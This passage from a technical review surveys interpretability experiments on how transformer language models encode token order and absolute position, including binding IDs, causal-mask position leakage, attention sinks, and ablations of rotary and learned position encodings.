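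Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, tested this in Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each model, he took the last-token states for questions about two different facts in the same list and averaged the difference between them over many lists. He then added this average difference to the last-token state for a question about a list with new names and foods. For example, adding the difference between "first" and "second" to the state for a question about the first fact should make the model give the answer from the second. Across all such changes in lists of four facts, the edit produced the intended answer 84.1% of the time in Qwen, 53.9% in Gemma and 36.2% in Llama. Adding random vectors of the same length almost never produced it.

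To separate order from distance, Zhou computed the differences on lists of equally long facts and applied them to lists with longer facts or filler. Suppose each fact takes six tokens and a filler paragraph of 12 tokens comes before the question:

| | Fact 1 | Fact 2 | Fact 3 | Fact 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the question, equal lengths | 24 | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| Distance with the filler paragraph | 36 | 30 | 24 | 18 |

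If an edit that moves the model from the first fact to the second encodes order, it should still select fact 2. If it encodes a distance of 18 tokens, it should select fact 4.

When order and distance predicted different facts, the models chose the one predicted by order far more often, by 72 percentage points in Qwen, 59 in Gemma and 28 in Llama. The lead is smaller in Llama partly because the edit often failed there regardless of the lengths. Zhou separately tested whether the edit might instead encode a change in distance, here six tokens closer to the question, which would also select fact 2 in the table. Order still led by 61, 65 and 18 points.

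The order index seems to count facts rather than names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. In every model, for at least 96% of questions about such lists, the state at the last token was closer to the typical state for the fact's order than for the name's order. In a list with one name per fact, the two orders are the same, so this difference can't be seen.

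In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) controlled for token position in another way, by repeating a fixed dummy statement, such as "the PC is in Box Z", before the boxes of interest. Each repetition raises the position IDs of the later boxes but adds no new box, so their order among distinct boxes stays the same. Two boxes can then have the same position ID but a different order index, or the reverse. Filler can do this too, but the dummy statement keeps the prompt's sentence pattern.

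### Why moving a word had so little effect

These results are compatible with those of Feng and Steinhardt, who found that rotating the stored keys of two names or countries to each other's position IDs barely changed LLaMA-30B's answers, a property they called position independence. Their edit changed where the words appeared to stand in the text, while Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the order index that the model used to look up the answer.

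Feng and Steinhardt proposed a label called the binding ID, which is an order index. They number the pairs from zero and give each word the number of its pair, regardless of what the word is. The model stores this number in the words' states when it reads the list, so rotating the keys later does not change it.

Another experiment in *Mixing Mechanisms* does almost the opposite. The receiving prompt is "The pen is in box A and the ball is in box Q. Which box is the ball in?" The source prompt contains the same two facts in reverse order. The researchers copied the state at "A" in the source prompt over the state at "A" in the receiving prompt, and did the same for "Q".

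Each box letter keeps its place in the receiving prompt, and the model rotates the letter's key by the angle for that place. But the copied state at "A" comes from a list in which box A was in the second pair. The ball is in the second pair of the receiving prompt, so a model that searches by order index should now answer "A", while one that searches for the box stored with "ball" should still answer "Q".

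In Gemma-2-2B, copying states at layers 12 to 19 gave nearly the same results as patching the last token. The order index was again most effective near the ends of the list. The two edits compare as follows:

| Edit | Places of the stored words | Order index in their states | Effect on answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating stored keys | exchanged | unchanged | small |
| Copying states from the reversed list | unchanged | exchanged | large at the ends of the list, weaker in the middle |

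Both results make sense if the model finds a word by an order index stored in its state rather than by the angle of its key. But the results come from different models, and the rotation experiment used lists of only two pairs. Running both edits on the same model and the same long lists would be a more direct test. Neither edit shows how the model computes the order index, and it may well use position IDs to do so.

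### What two or three pairs could not reveal

The order index works best for the first and last pairs in a list. A list of two has only those pairs, and a list of three adds one middle pair, which is next to both ends. So the studies with two or three pairs could find strong evidence for retrieval by order without testing the part of a list where it becomes unreliable.

Short lists also hide how imprecise the order index is. With only two possible answers, a patch can only switch the answer or leave it unchanged. A researcher can't see whether, in a longer list, a copied index of 10 would sometimes lead to the ninth group, or whether the model is choosing among several neighbours.

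Feng and Steinhardt found a sign of this problem in LLaMA-13B. They gave two pairs artificial binding vectors and varied the distance between the vectors. Accuracy was high when the vectors were far apart but fell to about 50% when they were close together, which means the model could no longer tell which country went with which name. In ordinary lists of two, the vectors are evidently far enough apart for the model to distinguish the pairs.

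Earlier results on longer lists had already suggested that order alone doesn't fully explain a model's answers. Dai and colleagues used seven boxes and edited a box's state in steps along a direction that encodes order. In one example, the objects in the list were coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat, and the model answered "coffee" before any edit. After the six successive steps, it answered "stone", "map", "map", "string", "watch" and "meat", repeating "map" and skipping "coat", which is in the middle of the list. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) also concluded that models track the position of the right item in such lists. But Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that in both studies, order alone predicted the model's behavior rather poorly.

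Zhou's measurements help explain why the problem appears only as lists grow. He measured the gaps between the typical last-token states for questions about neighbouring facts. In Gemma-3-4B, the second gap was about 0.64 times the first, the third about 0.42 times and the fourth about 0.19 times. These ratios stayed nearly the same when he removed later facts from the list, so a list of three contains only the two widest gaps. In lists of four to eight facts, his edit was less likely to reach a fact whose state lay close to a neighbour's.

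## Removing position signals from a model

The experiments so far changed the position or order of words. Another approach is to remove position information and see what the model can no longer do. But a model has several sources of position information. Removing one leaves the others in place and usually disturbs something besides position.

Rotary models have an absolute position signal to remove, even though rotation affects attention scores only through the distance between tokens. In *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) find that attention in these models varies with absolute position, and they trace this to the causal mask and the residual stream.

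### Position from the causal mask

An attention head turns its scores into weights by dividing by a sum over all the tokens it can attend to. Under a causal mask, this sum has more terms at later tokens. If all the scores are equal, the fifth token divides its attention among five tokens, including itself, so the previous token gets a weight of 1/5. At the fiftieth token, the previous token gets a weight of 1/50, even though it is still one step away.

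More generally, suppose the score depends only on distance, and write $f(i-j)$ for the score between tokens $i$ and $j$, counting from zero. The weight is

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{f(i-j)}}{Z_i}, \qquad Z_i = \sum_{d=0}^{i} e^{f(d)}$$

The numerator depends only on distance, but $Z_i$ gains a term with every token. If $e^{f(d)}$ halves with each step back, $Z_i$ is $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \ldots$ and never exceeds 2, so the previous token's weight barely changes, from 0.258 at the fifth token to 0.250 at the fiftieth. A head that concentrates on nearby tokens therefore carries little information about absolute position, while a head that spreads its attention evenly carries much more, especially near the start of the text.

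Later layers can use this information because the attention weights affect the head's output. Suppose a head with equal attention scores averages a value that is 1 at the start token and 0 everywhere else. Its output is 0.2 at the fifth token and 0.02 at the fiftieth. The head adds this output to the residual stream, which gives the model a rough position marker that doesn't come from a position encoding.

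*Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) shows how quickly position information emerges in models with no position encoding. It measured how reliably neighbouring tokens have similar states. The score was 0.39 for the token embeddings of an untrained model and 0.54 for those of a trained one, but at least 0.84 after one layer of causal attention. Attention at neighbouring tokens averages over almost the same words, so their states become similar even before training.

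### Measuring absolute position in attention scores

To measure how much absolute position affects a head, Ruscio and colleagues sampled 4,000 pairs of tokens and fitted two regressions to the head's scores. The baseline has one free number for each distance, so it predicts the average score at that distance. The full version also includes the positions $i$ and $j$. The leakage is the additional share of the variation that the full version explains:

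$$\Delta R^2 = R^2_{\text{full}} - R^2_{\text{base}}$$

The baseline must have a separate value for each distance because rotation makes scores rise and fall in waves as distance grows. Suppose a head's scores at distances 1 to 4 are 1, −1, 1 and −1, whatever the absolute positions. A straight line explains only 20% of this variation. If $i$ and $j$ then explained some of the rest, the head would seem to use absolute position. Separate values explain all of the variation, leaving none for $i$ and $j$ to explain.

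On Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens, the average leakage was 0.014 in Llama-3.2-3B, 0.015 in Qwen-2.5-3B and 0.018 in Mistral-7B. Absolute position therefore explains only 1–2% of the variation in a typical head's scores, although one head in Mistral reached 24%. The effect is strongest at the start of the text, where the average leakage was between 0.25 and 0.31 for the first five tokens, compared with about 0.03 for tokens 13 to 25. We would expect this pattern from the causal mask, since adding a sixth term to a sum changes it much more than adding a fifty-first.

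### Removing the rotation or the mask

Ruscio and colleagues then changed the attention calculation in every layer and measured the leakage again. They removed the rotation, scrambled it by reassigning the rotation speeds to other dimensions, or removed the causal mask so that every token could attend to the whole text:

| Model | Unchanged | No rotation | Scrambled rotation | No causal mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
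| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0143 | 0.0413 (2.9×) | 0.0388 (2.7×) | 0.0051 (0.35×) |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.0153 | 0.0496 (3.2×) | 0.0370 (2.4×) | 0.0014 (0.09×) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.0182 | 0.0391 (2.1×) | 0.0386 (2.1×) | 0.0022 (0.12×) |

Removing the "position encoding" made absolute position two to three times as prominent. Ruscio and colleagues explain that rotation normally obscures position information in the states, and that without rotation the queries and keys expose it directly.

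Part of the rise could also come from the measure, which is a share of total variation. Suppose absolute position accounts for 1 unit of variation out of 100, and rotation accounts for 60. Removing the rotation leaves 40 units, so the share due to absolute position rises from 0.01 to 0.025 even though its effect has not changed. Either way, this ablation removes distance and leaves absolute position in place.

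Removing the mask had the opposite effect, reducing leakage to between 9% and 35% of its original level. Ruscio and colleagues attribute the lost part to the mask and the remainder to the residual stream. They acknowledge that the models were trained only with a mask, so removing it takes them outside their training conditions. They also acknowledge that the split assumes the two parts are additive, which is false if removing the mask changes the states themselves.

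That second limit is serious because the researchers measured scores before the division by $Z_i$, so $Z_i$ can't affect the scores in its own layer. It can affect scores in later layers only through the residual stream, which also changes when the mask is removed from every layer. The drop is good evidence that most of the absolute position information depends on the mask, but it doesn't separate the effect of the mask from that of the residual stream.

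The exact shares are also uncertain. In Llama-3.2-3B, 35% of the leakage remained overall, but a separate layer-by-layer analysis found that 50–70% remained in every layer. An overall share from the same data would fall within the range of the layer shares, so the two analyses must differ in some way.

### What else removing rotation disturbs

Ruscio and colleagues did not test how leakage affects a model's answers. *Two Principles for Autoregressive Language Modeling* (2026) measured task performance after a more selective ablation. It removed the rotation from two neighbouring groups of speeds at a time in a model with 380 million parameters, and left the rest of the model unchanged. The most harmful of the ten removals reduced average accuracy on six retrieval tasks from 27.7% to 21.6%, while accuracy on commonsense questions stayed at about 42.6%. The other nine removals changed the model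 in a similar way but harmed retrieval less, so general disruption is a less likely explanation for the drop than it would be if all the rotation had been removed at once.

Even a partial removal can change more than its name suggests. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) removes only the directional part of rotation. For one pair of dimensions, the score at $d$ steps back has the form

$$A\cos(\theta d) + B\sin(\theta d)$$

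Dropping the sine term gives a token $d$ steps ahead the same score as one $d$ steps back. This may seem harmless in a model that can't look ahead, but it also changes which earlier token scores highest. With $A = B = 1$ and $\theta = 45°$:

| Steps back | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both terms | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| Cosine only | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.00 |

The highest score moves from the previous token to the current one. A head that depended on this pair would stop attending to the previous token, but its scores would still vary with distance.

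A drop in performance after such an ablation also doesn't show that the task requires the encoding. *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers* (2025) trained versions of GPT-2 small with the position vectors multiplied by 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2. All five predicted text about equally well, including the one with no position vectors. A model can learn during training to rely on the causal mask instead, but once it has been trained with an encoding, its later layers depend on that encoding. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) removes rotation from trained models, which must then be trained briefly to restore their performance. Without that further training, an ablation measures both how much this particular model relies on rotation and the disruption caused by suddenly removing it.

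### What makes the first token special

Under a causal mask, the first token can attend only to itself, so its state at every layer depends on that token alone. Llama and Mistral normally put the same special start token before every text, and Ruscio and colleagues confirmed that its state was identical across eight prompts at every layer they checked. Its norm was also about 14 times that of a typical state later in the text. Many heads direct much of their attention to this token, which researchers call an attention sink.

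The start token gives the rest of the text a fixed reference point, so it could be a source of absolute position. To test this, Ruscio and colleagues replaced its embedding in Llama-3.2-3B with that of a random token. With the causal mask removed, the replacement reduced leakage among the first five tokens from 0.115 to 0.068, which is about 40% of the leakage they attribute to the residual stream. They could not identify the source of the other 60%.

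Removing the mask lets the first token attend to the whole text, so its state no longer depends only on its own embedding. The experiment shows that the start token matters in the altered model, but its effect could be larger or smaller in the ordinary model.

In a more thorough attempt to remove the position signal, the researchers replaced the first token's state at every layer with an average of states from the middle of the same text, but leakage rose to 0.147. They suggest that the averages varied from one text to the next, and that the regression attributed this new variation at the first position to absolute position.

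In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) separated three things that normally coincide at the start of a text: the start token, the first rotation angle, and a token that can attend only to itself. They counted a token as a sink for a head if it received more than 0.3 of the head's attention on average.

In Llama-3.2-3B without a start token, the first word was an attention sink for 92% of heads, whatever the word was. Giving that word's key the rotation of a random later position only lowered the figure to 91%. But forcing the sixteenth token to attend only to itself made it a sink for 74% of heads, up from 0.1%. The same intervention raised the share from 0% to 51% in Qwen2-7B, but only from 4% to 15% in Mistral.

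The start token itself also has an effect. When Kiya and colleagues moved it to the sixteenth position in Llama-3.2-3B, it became a sink there for 43% of heads, while the new first token was still a sink for 89%. Ruscio and colleagues attribute more of the sink to the token, because replacing it with an uncommon word almost removed the sink in the smaller Llama-3.2-1B. The two papers used different models and measures, so it remains unclear how much the token and the position each contribute.

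Changing the first token's position ID doesn't stop it from acting as the first token. Blocking a later token from attending to earlier text may make that token act like a first token too, drawing attention from the rest of the text.

Earlier work had found that later positions depend on the first few tokens. Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, averaged the states at each position over 32,000 texts and used the average as that position's vector. In a rotary version of TinyLlama, they removed these vectors from attention and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. Removing them from the first four tokens raised perplexity from 6.06 to 12.28, while removing them from tokens 4 to 256 raised it only to 6.24.

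The choice of replacement mattered even more. When Dong and colleagues removed only the difference between each of the first four position vectors and the average over all positions, perplexity exceeded 1,000. This edit removed less, because it left the average position vector in place, but it did far more damage. The average at each position may also contain information other than position. For example, if every text begins with the same start token, the average state at the first position includes that token's content.

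### Ablations that did less than a random one

If absolute position came from a few heads or one direction in the residual stream, an experimenter could remove it without disturbing much else. Ruscio and colleagues tried this in Llama-3.2-1B:

| Ablation | Reduction in average leakage |
|---|---|
| The direction that best predicts position | 3% |
| The 52 heads that attend most to the sink | 8% |
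| 52 random heads | 17% |

Damaging the 52 heads that seemed most relevant reduced the measure by 8%, a smaller effect than damaging 52 random heads. Without the random control, this reduction could have been mistaken for evidence that these heads carry part of the position signal.

Removing the single direction has no matching control, since it is a much smaller change than switching off 52 heads. But its 3% effect shows that being able to predict position from a direction is weak evidence that the heads depend on that direction. Ruscio and colleagues conclude that the signal is spread over many directions and partly arises in the attention sums of all heads. That would explain why no small ablation removes it.

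### Shifting the IDs or adding text

Since absolute position is so hard to remove, an experimenter might prefer to change it and see whether the answer changes. Suppose a word in a rotary model has position ID 10, with the start token at 0, and the experimenter wants to move the word 50 positions later:

| Edit | Word's ID | Terms in its attention sum | Distance from start token | New text before it |
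|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 11 | 10 | none |
| Add 50 to every ID | **60** | 11 | 10 | none |
| Add 50 to every ID except the start token's | **60** | 11 | **60** | none |
| Insert 50 tokens of text after the start token | **60** | **61** | **60** | **50 tokens** |

Adding 50 to every position ID does not change a purely rotary model's output in exact arithmetic, as the width-invariance theorem implied. It also does not change the number of terms in each attention sum, which depends on how many tokens the mask lets through. The mask still provides absolute position information, so an unchanged answer does not show that the model ignores absolute position.

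*A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) tested this on 33 models. Twelve had learned position tables, sixteen were rotary, and five used ALiBi, which subtracts a penalty from each score in proportion to distance. Each model answered 3,000 items, with tasks that included copying words, adding numbers and retrieving values from a list. Across several kinds of shift that kept the distances between tokens, the 21 rotary and ALiBi models changed 40 of 948,000 answers in fp32. When every position ID was shifted by 256, the models with learned tables changed 70–100% of their answers.

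A control showed that the rotary models' stability was not due to an insensitive test. The researchers kept the position IDs of the first part of each prompt and shifted only the rest, which increased the distance between the two parts. With a shift of 64, accuracy fell by up to 0.44. The change was statistically significant in 63 of the 64 combinations of rotary model and shift. Shifting everything except the start token, as in the third row of the table above, is a smaller version of the same intervention.

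At lower precision, even a uniform shift has some effect. *When Precision Meets Position* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that shifting all position IDs changed the attention weights of LLaMA-2-7B in bf16 but not in fp32, and that most of the difference was in attention to the first token. In the comparison of 33 models, the effect on answers was small. In bf16, every rotary model except one very small one stayed within 0.022 of its unshifted accuracy.

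Inserting real text makes the largest change because it alters everything in the table at once. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) placed irrelevant text before, inside or after a question. The text lowered the logit of the right answer by a similar amount in all three places, and the effect levelled off at about 50 tokens. The paper concludes that the damage depends on content rather than absolute position.

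This comparison rules out an effect that depends on where the text is placed, but not an effect of the longer attention sum, because the final token attends to the same number of extra tokens in all three cases. The levelling off is some evidence against the latter, since the sum continues to grow after 50 tokens.

Much longer insertions may behave differently. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) replaced irrelevant words with whitespace and found that performance still usually fell as the input grew, though in one case it improved by 8.6% at 30,000 tokens. Performance also fell when the relevant evidence was moved to just before the question, which kept the distance between them fixed. The model still attends to whitespace, so whitespace tokens add terms to the attention sums just as words do.

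An experimenter can separate some of these effects by inserting the 50 tokens and then blocking all attention to them. The word keeps its ID of 60 and its new distance from the start token, but blocking removes the extra terms and content. The difference between the blocked and unblocked versions is their combined effect.

### Scaling a channel that tracks position

Some researchers edit position information in the hidden states instead of changing the input. In *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked for channels (single numbers in the hidden state) that rise or fall steadily from the beginning of a text to the end. They averaged states over 2,000 random strings so that the effects of particular words would mostly cancel out. Every model they studied had such channels, including one with no position encoding.

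These channels depend mainly on the causal mask. In Mistral-7B, subtracting 200 from the position IDs of tokens 400 to 600 barely changed the channel, while preventing the same tokens from attending to the first 400 changed it a lot. An earlier version of the work, *Mitigate Position Bias in Large Language Models via Scaling a Single Dimension* (2024), concluded that the causal mask creates position-specific states. Ruscio and colleagues later removed the mask entirely, and their findings agree with this.

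Models often neglect information in the middle of long prompts. To counter this, Yu and colleagues multiplied one channel by a factor such as 0, which removes it, or −1, which reverses its sign. On questions with 20 documents, one of which held the answer, this raised LLaMA-2-7B's average accuracy from 31.3% to 40.6%.

The edit redistributes attention more than it removes a bias. In a task where the model looked up one of 140 stored values, the edit raised LLaMA-2-7B's average accuracy from 55.6% to 63.8%, but lowered its accuracy from 77.6% to 63.6% when the right value came first. It also lowered LLaMA-2-13B's average accuracy on this task from 71.0% to 53.9%. When the researchers lowered the channel directly for one stored pair in Mistral-7B, attention to that pair rose sharply whether or not it was the right one.

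The channel's values on a single text depend mostly on the words, and the trend with position appears clearly only after averaging, so setting the channel to zero also removes some information about the words. To limit this loss, Yu and colleagues scaled the channel only in the middle layers, and only when computing the last token's attention. Scaling it everywhere made the models unstable, as did choosing a poor channel or scaling factor. With the limited edit, scores on a general knowledge test barely changed.

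They chose the channel from the ten smoothest candidates, taking the one that most improved performance on a small set of retrieval questions. This is a sensible way to improve a model, but it selects for useful side effects as well as for position. Ruscio and colleagues' random heads show why the improvement can't be credited to position without a comparison with equally large changes to other channels.

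Yu and colleagues also tried cropping the attention mask in early layers so that the words of the right pair could attend only to each other and the first token. Attention to the pair rose in later layers, and accuracy improved even in the middle of the list. Changing the pair's position IDs helped much less. Cropping makes the pair look as if it came near the start, but it also removes the influence of all the preceding pairs. It may also turn the pair's tokens into attention sinks, since Kiya and colleagues' results suggest this can happen to tokens with little else to attend to. Keeping the first token visible probably reduces this effect, but cropping unrelated words elsewhere in the prompt would be a useful control.

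### Editing GPT-2's position table

In GPT-2, position seems easier to remove because it enters through a table of position vectors. The experimenter can replace each vector with the average of its group of ten, so that ten neighbouring tokens receive the same vector. This should disable previous-token heads, which attend mainly to the token just before the current one.

In GPT-2 small, the clearest previous-token head, head 11 in layer 4, attends almost exactly as before when the positional embedding table is blurred by averaging over ten neighbouring rows. The blurred table still indicates roughly where a token is, because the rows form a smooth curve (*GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*) and the average of ten neighbours lies close to each of them. The causal mask also helps to restore the finer detail, because heads in the first layers attend broadly to earlier tokens and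 write new position information into the residual stream.

Blurring that rebuilt information just before layer 2 disrupts the previous-token heads there, but blurring it just before layer 4 has little effect on head 11, because the earlier previous-token heads have already marked which token came before. The same kind of edit can make position seem essential or irrelevant, depending on the layer.

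Blocking attention interferes more directly. If every fifth token can't attend to the one before it in layers 0 to 3, head 11 can no longer locate the previous token at those positions, even with the position table intact. But the block also prevents those tokens from receiving the previous token's content in those layers, so it doesn't isolate position either.

Edits to the table can also change the attention sink. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) finds that the key computed from the first position's vector points in nearly the same direction as a constant that many heads add to their queries. Keys from other positions tend to point away from that constant. Averaging the first ten rows mixes the first position's vector with the others, which could weaken attention to the first token throughout the text. An experimenter who wants to blur only the order of nearby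 words should therefore leave the first row unchanged.
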